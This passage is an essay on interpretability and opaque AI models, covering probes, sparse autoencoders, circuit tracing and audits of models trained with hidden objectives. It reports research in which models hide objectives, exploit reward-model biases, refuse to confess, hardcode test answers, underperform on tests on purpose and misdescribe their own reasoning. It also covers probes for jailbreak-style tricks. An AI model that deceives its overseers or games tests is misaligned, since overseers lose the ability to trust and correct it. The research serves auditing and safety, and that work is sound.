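The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the same point with imaginary vehicles in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. The simplest has one sensor and one motor, and it goes faster when the sensor detects more of something, such as heat. Yet he expected people who watched it to conclude that "it is ALIVE" (quoted in the course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*).

The next vehicles have two light sensors at the front and two motors, one for each wheel. Suppose that there is a lamp ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. In some vehicles each motor runs at the speed its sensor reads. In others light slows the motor, which runs at 10 minus the reading. The wires may go straight back or cross over:

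| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | Nearer the lamp | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, light speeds the motor | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Goes faster | Fear |
| Crossed, light speeds the motor | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Goes faster | Aggression |
| Straight, light slows the motor | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Slows down | Love |
| Crossed, light slows the motor | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Slows down | Exploration |

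At this spot the aggressive vehicle and the loving one move in the same way. Closer to the lamp, where the readings rise to 8 and 6, the aggressive one's wheels turn at 6 and 8 and it speeds toward the lamp, while the loving one's wheels turn at 2 and 4 as it slows to a halt.

According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, Braitenberg's law of uphill analysis and downhill invention states that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Shalizi, in a review of the book, takes some encouragement from this, since the mechanisms nature uses may be less complicated than they look from outside.

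The vehicles are good evidence that casual observers overrate simple mechanisms, but weaker evidence that understanding a mechanism requires opening it. An experimenter who moved the lamp and measured the speed of each wheel could fill in the whole table without opening the vehicle, and would then have no use for words like "fear". But she would have to think of measuring the wheels, and someone who already believed the vehicle was afraid of the lamp might not.

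### Who wants models opened, and why

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook defend the conclusion on philosophical grounds in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They say that most research on explaining AI applies separate methods to separate questions and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They think society needs that kind of understanding to have safe systems. They propose mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to find out how the parts of an organism work together.

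The comparison with biology is fair, because biologists also study things that nobody designed. But it doesn't establish that safety always requires knowing the whole mechanism. Doctors have used some drugs safely for decades based on trials, without knowing how the drugs worked. They did lack a good way to predict how the drugs would affect kinds of patients who had not been in the trials.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues base their argument on how AI systems are audited. Outside auditors of leading systems had mostly been limited to sending questions and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and internal activations too, and to be able to calculate gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number in the input or the model changed slightly.

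An auditor who can only query the loan program learns that it refuses an applicant who earns 50 and owes 20. If she can open the program, she also sees that the applicant scored 10, that each extra thousand of income adds 1 to the score, and that each thousand of debt subtracts 2. She can then calculate the nearest application that the program would approve, which an outsider would have to find by trial and error. Similarly, an auditor who has a language model's gradients can search systematically for inputs that make it misbehave. She can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back.

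Casper and colleagues also ask for a third kind of access, to the developer's training data, code, documents and internal test results. So they don't hold that opening a model is the only way to learn what its answers leave out. They make a strong case that auditors who can only question a model will miss things, which is a more modest claim than the fourth premise.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the time left to understand AI systems was short. He thought systems with the combined ability of a large group of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people to have no idea how they worked. He was especially worried that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power. A model that was good at deception would behave well whenever it could tell it was being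 tested. More tests of the same kind would never expose it, just as they would never expose a Box B that applied the right rule during tests and another rule afterwards.

Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to reliably detect most problems in models by looking inside them. The company sells such models and funds research into their internals, so he has an interest in both. His argument gives a good reason to want a method that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in tests, but needing such a method isn't evidence that researchers can develop one in time.

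### Understanding the world with an opaque model

Sullivan is the best-known critic of the idea that opacity limits understanding, although her claim is about understanding the world rather than the model. She argues that the limit comes from link uncertainty, meaning weak evidence connecting the model to the world. One of her main examples is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They used it to predict which of 78 diseases would appear in a group of 76,214 patients. It was more accurate than competing methods and did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its developers said that they could build such models but didn't know how the models worked.

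Sullivan thinks that Deep Patient already explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. It doesn't explain why a particular patient becomes ill, which she attributes to gaps in medical knowledge. For example, the network did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient's condition. If so, the network's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan would fill the gaps in medical knowledge with clinical trials and long-term studies of patients.

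She then compares Deep Patient with the network that recognises melanomas and the one that guesses sexual orientation from faces. All three are about equally opaque, but scientists can learn much more about the world from the melanoma network than from Deep Patient, and least from the sexual orientation network. She concludes that the strength of the link explains the difference.

This comparison suggests that the quality of the links matters, but it can't show that opacity makes no difference, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To test whether opacity matters, Sullivan would need to compare two models with equally good links, only one of which is opaque.

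Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that her claim depends on what "understanding" means. If it means something weak, she may be right, but then she hasn't claimed much. If it means being able to explain why something happens, they argue that poor understanding of deep networks limits what people can understand by using them.

Räz and Beisbart have the stronger argument here. To test the link between Deep Patient and disease in a clinical trial, researchers must first know what the model has found, such as which combination of entries in the records goes with schizophrenia. Sullivan partly agrees. She says scientists can understand very little with a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on rough methods of inspection, such as maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a network. So she and her critics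 disagree mainly about how much people need to know about a model's workings.

The argument for opening models would still hold even if Sullivan were completely right, because it concerns understanding the model itself, and she agrees that hidden steps can hinder that understanding.

### Pictures of black holes

Astronomers have to decide whether to trust programs they can't follow. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world so that they act like a single Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Many different images fit the data it collects, so programs choose among them by adding assumptions, such as that the image should be fairly smooth. The collaboration trusts a feature only if different methods produce it. Different methods produce a ring around the black hole in the galaxy M87, but the bright spots on the ring move when the method changes, so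 the astronomers ignore the spots.

The work is slow. The first picture, released in 2019, used observations from 2017, and observations from 2021 had to wait until 2025. Machine learning could speed it up, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask when astronomers should trust a method that they can't see through. They propose these conditions:

- The training examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
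- Researchers keep track of the biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They first test the method where other methods have already produced trusted answers.
- Where there are no such answers, they believe a result only if independent methods also reach it.

Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist on an interpretable method when astronomers meet the conditions that apply to their case. They point to a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. Over 11,000 volunteers marked asteroid trails, and researchers used the results to train a network, which found 2,487 more candidates in the full archive. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701 without needing to know how the network recognised a trail. Nearly a third of the candidates went unconfirmed, so the search depended heavily on this checking.

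Doboszewski and Elder reach a different conclusion about another kind of program, simulations of hot gas falling into a black hole. Astronomers compared these simulations with 11 observed facts about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None of the standard simulations matched all 11. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least once when the astronomers ran them for longer. The astronomers couldn't tell whether the simulations were missing some physics, one of the measurements was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder call this the more worrying kind of opacity, and say that in this case the box should be opened.

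These simulations involved no machine learning, and people had chosen all the physics in them, but the same distinction applies as with the loan boxes. Astronomers can find out whether a program is reliable, at least in familiar cases, without looking inside it. To repair a program that fails, they have to know which part caused the failure.

### How far outside evidence can go

For some models, wider testing is a good substitute for opening them, contrary to the fourth premise, which rules out any substitute. If the bank had tested Box B on randomly generated applications instead of past customers' applications, about 1 in 488 would have exposed the difference between B and A. Testing about 1,460 of these would have given the bank a 95 per cent chance of finding the difference.

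Rarer faults are much harder to find. If 1,000 random tests turn up no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail almost 300,000 times a day. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when it reads one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take over three million years.

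Knowing the training data helps a tester choose where to look. Someone who saw that the bank had no records from one postcode would test that postcode first. Doboszewski and Elder use this knowledge to judge PRIMO, a program that learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced a picture of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. They advise astronomers not to rely on any detail finer than the telescopes could make out, because it comes from the simulations and there is no independent way to check it. They could give this advice without examining what PRIMO had learned.

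However, training data show only where a model may go wrong, not what it will do there or why. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10 per cent, how much matter its simulated universe contained. The network's developers had trained it on galaxies from one family of simulations, and it failed when they tested it on galaxies from another. They discovered the failure without opening the network, but it is still unclear what the network had learned that caused it to fail.

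Evidence about mechanism is harder to get from outside, though response times can provide some. McDermott notes that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could catch a machine that answered both instantly. A table can avoid this by storing a delay with each reply. Boxes A and C might also take different times to answer, but if somebody programmed them to take the same time, no test through the ordinary inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

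"Only" is therefore too strong for prediction. People can determine a model's function from outside if it has few enough possible inputs to test them all, or determine it well enough if its failures are common and they know where to look. Large language models meet neither condition in full. The premise is much stronger for repair, because an engineer can't correct a part she hasn't found.

Opening a model can also make outside tests more informative. Suppose an engineer reads enough of Box A to learn that it subtracts some whole-number multiple of the debt from the income, compares the result with a pass mark and ignores the postcode. She doesn't know the multiple or the pass mark. By halving the range each time, she needs at most eight tests to find the lowest income that the program approves with no debt, which is 20. Eight more tests with a debt of 1 give 22. The pass mark is therefore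 20 and the multiple is 2, so she can predict from 16 tests how the program will treat all 4,040,100 applications. If she had opened the program and found Box C's table instead, each test would have revealed only one row.

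## What researchers have found by opening models

The argument for opening models depends on people being able to make sense of what they find inside. The numbers in a trained network have no labels, so researchers have had to develop ways to connect them to things a person would recognise. Using these methods, they have worked out how some very small networks operate and, in part, how some large ones do.

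### Reading a value from the activations

The simplest method is the probe, a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Hupkes and colleagues used probes to look for running totals in networks that did sums. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without a property, runs the network on them, and records the activations at a chosen layer. She then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted total is high for inputs with the property and low for the rest, and tests the weights on new inputs. This kind of probe is linear because it only multiplies and adds.

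A network can contain a piece of information that no single unit carries. For example, a loan network might have two units, one carrying income minus debt and the other income plus debt. For an applicant who earns 50 and owes 20, the units hold 30 and 70. Neither number is her income or her debt, but a probe that weights each unit by 1/2 gets her income, 15 + 35 = 50. With weights of −1/2 and 1/2, it gets her debt, −15 + 35 = 20.

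In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests came with extra text meant to trick the model into complying, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with tricks that were not in the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these, and the team thinks they could monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

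This shows that Gemma's activations contain the information, but not that Gemma uses it. The team counted a request as harmful even if the trick worked and the model complied, so a probe could correctly label a request that the model handled badly. A probe also finds only the property people trained it to find. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to sort requests and never examine what it has picked out.

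### Changing an activation to see what it does

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the information and see what happens to the output. In activation replacement, they run the network on two inputs and save the activations from one of them. They then run the network on the other input again, replacing some of its activations partway through with the saved ones.

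The program in Box A, for example, declines an applicant who earns 50 and owes 20, because it doubles the debt to 40 and gets a score of 10. It approves one who earns 50 and owes 10, because it doubles the debt to 20 and gets a score of 30. If an engineer reruns the first application but replaces the 40 with the 20 from the second, the score becomes 30 and the program approves, so the decision depends on that number. A related test, called ablation, removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value.

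Replacement gives better evidence than a probe about what causes an output, but its results are easy to overinterpret. If a network has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may change nothing even though the network normally uses both. Replacement can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

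### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these kinds of evidence to explain how a small network does modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 instead of 113, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

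The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles, as a clock does. It uses five different clocks, on which an increase of 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the k = 14 clock, each step is about 44.6 degrees. The network works out 100 + 50 like this:

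1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at A = 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 50 is at B = 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.86

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) ≈ −0.50

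   These belong to an angle of 210.3 degrees. That is where the hand points for 150, and also for 37, because 113 steps always bring it back to the same place.
3. For each possible answer, at angle C, it calculates

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

   which is 1 if the answer is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.
4. It does the same on the other four clocks, adds up the results for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

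The network needs more than one clock because a wrong answer can come very close on any one of them. On the k = 14 clock, 29 is almost exactly where 37 is. If all five clocks count equally, the scores for three possible answers are:

| Clock | Answer 37 | Answer 36 | Answer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| k = 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| k = 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| k = 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
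| k = 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The network's weights and activations rise and fall in waves at these five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing nearly all the others slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the network's final scores with a formula built only from the five cosines, which reduced the errors on new pairs further.

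Testing all 12,769 pairs would have shown what function this network computes, but would not have revealed the clocks. Opening the network also showed that it gradually learned to add. It was building the clocks while it still relied on memorised answers, but its test results jumped only when training removed the memorised part, so the learning looked sudden from the tests alone.

This is a very favourable case for interpretability, because the network had a single layer and did one task whose mathematics people already understood. The result may not apply even to other networks that do the same arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms.

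### Splitting activations into features

A language model deals with far more subjects than a model trained only on modular addition, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated ones. One likely reason is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many units that they hope will each correspond to one concept.

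A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to find such patterns. It takes in the model's activations at one layer, h, and turns them into a much longer list of numbers, f, one for each feature. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In its basic form, training makes this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of the activations, so the first part is the squared error. No f can be negative, so the second part is a penalty that grows as more features become active. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts. A high λ gives short, readable lists of active features but makes ĥ less accurate.

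Suppose a model has two units, with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features. Feature P adds 1 to the first unit, Q adds 1 to the second, and R adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of P and 4 of Q, or with 5 of R. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using P and Q and 0.5 for using R, so training favours R. A researcher would then read the texts on which R is most active and give R a label, such as "Texas".

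This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations afterwards, so R may be something the model uses or just a compact way to describe them. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and look at the output.

Smith and colleagues found that detectors built from a few meaningful sparse autoencoder features did worse than their ordinary probes at the same task. They had expected these detectors to rely less on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so to work better on new tricks. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar ones, but was clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new collections. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

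The team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, but it gave basic research on them a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. It did find one good use for them, which was finding flaws in a dataset. Their features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have relied on these differences instead of detecting harm. The team removed the differences before comparing the methods, which helped the probes, and the probes outperformed the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also expose flaws of this kind, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors brought no consistent improvement.

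Marks thinks the harmful-request test counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general more than against sparse autoencoders in particular. He argues that even an autoencoder that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce detectors that work better on new examples. He may be right about the detectors built from a few features. But Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the activations the autoencoders rebuilt. These probes did significantly worse on new examples than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoders had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful requests.

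How much sparse autoencoders lose in general is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Activations in a real model may be easier or harder to split into features than the artificial ones, but the result is a reason not to trust a feature just because someone has found a plausible label for it.

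### Tracing one answer through a language model

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers need to know which features affect which others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to draw this as an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. A language model of this type alternates between layers that move information from one word to another, called attention, and layers of ordinary units that process it. The replacement imitates the ordinary units using features, and its loss again combines copying errors with a penalty for active features.
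2. They run one prompt and add corrections wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the two give the same output. They copy the attention from the original and hold it fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. This is the feature's activation times the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 2 adds 6.
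4. They delete the least important features and connections, typically leaving a tenth of the features while losing about a fifth of the explained effect. They label what remains and group similar features together.
5. They return to the original model and suppress or replace groups of features, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original model. Without the corrections, their best replacement for a small language model chose the same next word-piece as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, all of which the original got right without being very sure. The corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them.

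Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The answer alone could not show whether the model had memorised it from a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two steps.

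They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses separate groups of features, rather than working from right to left and carrying the 1 as children learn to do at school. One group estimates the size of the answer, treating the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arriving at roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits, and contains what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

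When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph showed nothing like this. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and had separately learned to do it, so someone who relied on its description would have been wrong about how it added.

The table feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in text that didn't obviously involve addition. In one reference to a scientific journal, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36. Volumes came out yearly, and the year before the first volume ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 had to end in 5. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. This is better evidence than the graph alone that the feature represents adding those digits.

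These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small part of the mechanism. The estimate is rough and depends on what they counted as satisfying. Some of their tests also needed unusually strong changes. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level.

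The researchers also hold attention fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the antonym example, the graph left out an important step that seems to work by redirecting attention.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measure how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later in the text, and average the results over a thousand varied prompts. They can then list the words that any new set of activations generally makes the model most likely to produce, even if it produces none of them in that instance.

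In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each had one unstated step, replacing the step with a randomly chosen alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the alternative in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

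Another of their experiments shows why reading activations isn't enough. They gave the model a Spanish passage and several tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task. When they swapped it for "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence they had inserted. The results were similar for eight passages. A probe for the passage's language might have succeeded in every task, which could easily have led a researcher to conclude that the model was using the same activations each time.

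Gurnee and colleagues compare the function of the patterns they found to that of a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the human brain makes some information widely available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The lens covers only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it finds account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations. Much of the model's routine work, such as continuing a text in the right language, seems to depend on the rest.

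### Looking for a hidden objective

Amodei wants researchers to open models to find problems that tests would miss. To see whether people could do this, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, these programs gave higher scores to, for instance, recipes that contained chocolate and poems followed by a verse about the poem. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit the others, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

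Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Interpretability was not necessarily responsible for all three successes, because the evidence was in the training data as well as inside the model. Anyone with the data could look for the invented documents using semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning and doesn't involve opening the model. Marks later wrote that semantic search had proved a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in the experiment, and that the training data was easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised.

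Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of the same model and found a feature for the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same questions outside a conversation. Suppressing this feature and similar ones cut the chance that the model would begin an extra verse after a poem from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. For recipes, the graph showed that the model also had a tendency to suggest chocolate that didn't depend on these features. An auditor could have learned the model's likely objective from the training documents, but not that it was active in every conversation tested or that the chocolate suggestions had a second cause.

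However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, so this didn't test whether they could have discovered it. They warn that their method would very probably miss important problems in other models, and that finding none would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. That fell well short of the reliable detection Amodei hoped for by 2027.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat many times, so they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia in discussions of policy. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

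The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not open the model, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another language model to write the beginnings of many varied texts, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. None of the tools that opened the model did as well, and one, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

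The value of opening a model depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it. They had taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it and others through examples of conversations. They had also used a weaker and a stronger method of training models not to confess. Averaged over the five tools that opened the model, the effects on the auditor's success rate were:

| Taught through | Training not to confess | Effect of opening the model |
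|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
| Conversations | Weaker | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down by 3.8 points |

One behaviour was expressing doubts about laws regulating AI. On one model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in only 1 of 16 investigations when limited to conversations. It succeeded in 8 when given features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of governments, and in 15 when given the text-continuation tool. That tool worked best on models taught through documents, probably because it led them to write text similar to those documents. If so, the easiest evidence to find again came from the training data, even though the auditor could not see the data directly.

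Some of the failures were the auditor's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might learn more from the same tools. However, the models may have been easier to investigate than real ones, since the researchers had trained each one to have a particular flaw.

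Other experiments have favoured opening models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite two from 2025. In one, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question models failed to identify those that were deliberately doing badly on tests. In the other, by Minder and colleagues, a language model compared a model's activations from before and after extra training. It identified the subject of that training much better than auditors that used only prompts. This method needs a copy of the model from before the extra training, which an outside auditor may not have.

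*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain why questioning a model works in some cases and not in others. The researchers gave models known biases, let them write out their reasoning before answering, and had an auditing program look for the biases. They also measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used its bias when it gave a biased answer. The more often it did, the more often the auditor succeeded without opening the model (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors will therefore most need other evidence when a model does not write down what influences it. But in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, opening the model did not help with the models trained most strongly against confessing.

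## Whether a description of the insides amounts to understanding

Anyone with a network's weights can see every part of it and change any part to see what happens. It is less clear when this amounts to understanding how the network works. One way to find out is to use similar methods on a machine that people already understand.

### A chip with no secrets

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, analysed a simulated microprocessor the way neuroscientists analyse recordings from a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every wire while the chip started one of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

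The researchers already knew what a good explanation of how a processor works would look like, because engineering students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers.

In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture:

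| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

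Suppose one game adds only small numbers, another sometimes adds large ones, and a certain transistor carries a 1 into a column that only large sums reach. Removing the transistor would stop the second game but not the first. The experiment would correctly show how removing the transistor affects these two games, but a researcher who concluded that it served only the second game would be surprised when a third game with large sums also failed.

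The other measurements had similar problems. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for finding which regions influence others got some connections right but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. It identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but these findings don't explain how the chip adds.

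The study is good evidence that complete data and precise interventions are not enough for understanding. It is weaker evidence that these methods can't work, because Jonas and Kording used only three games and simulated only the first ten seconds of each. They say the experiments would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known to look for an adder. The network that does clock arithmetic was easier to study because it did only one task and the researchers knew the relevant mathematics. A language model is more like the chip because it does many jobs with the same parts.

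### Understanding the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that people currently understand a network best through its architecture, its learning rule and its objective, the quantity that training is meant to increase or reduce. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

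Their argument is about compression. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any such set leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects is probably more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and nobody could work these facts out from a general principle. A network with as much knowledge of the world must store many such facts, so a short description of its weights would leave most of them out.

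They also propose a demanding test, that a description of a trained network should let somebody write a working network by hand instead of training one. The clock account of modular addition arguably passes, since a programmer could use it to build a network that does such addition. Nobody can do this for a language model.

The problem with the proposal is that the recipe doesn't determine what a network has learned. The same 100 lines of code could produce a network that recognises cats or one that recognises tumours, depending on the photographs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information comes from the data, which nobody can usefully communicate in full. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) compares such explanations to evolutionary ones in biology, which can show why a structure is useful, but says the link from objective, architecture and training to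 the finished network is "typically not rigorous". As with Box B, knowing which customers a program never saw in training doesn't show how it treats them.

The proposal therefore suits someone who wants to build a better network, or a neuroscientist who wants to know why a brain region came to respond as it does. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) uses objectives, data and learning rules to study the brain in this way. The proposal is much less helpful to someone asking why a finished network gave a particular answer. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day find a compact way to describe trained networks. A network too complicated to describe as a whole may still have simple parts.

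### Many explanations of one network

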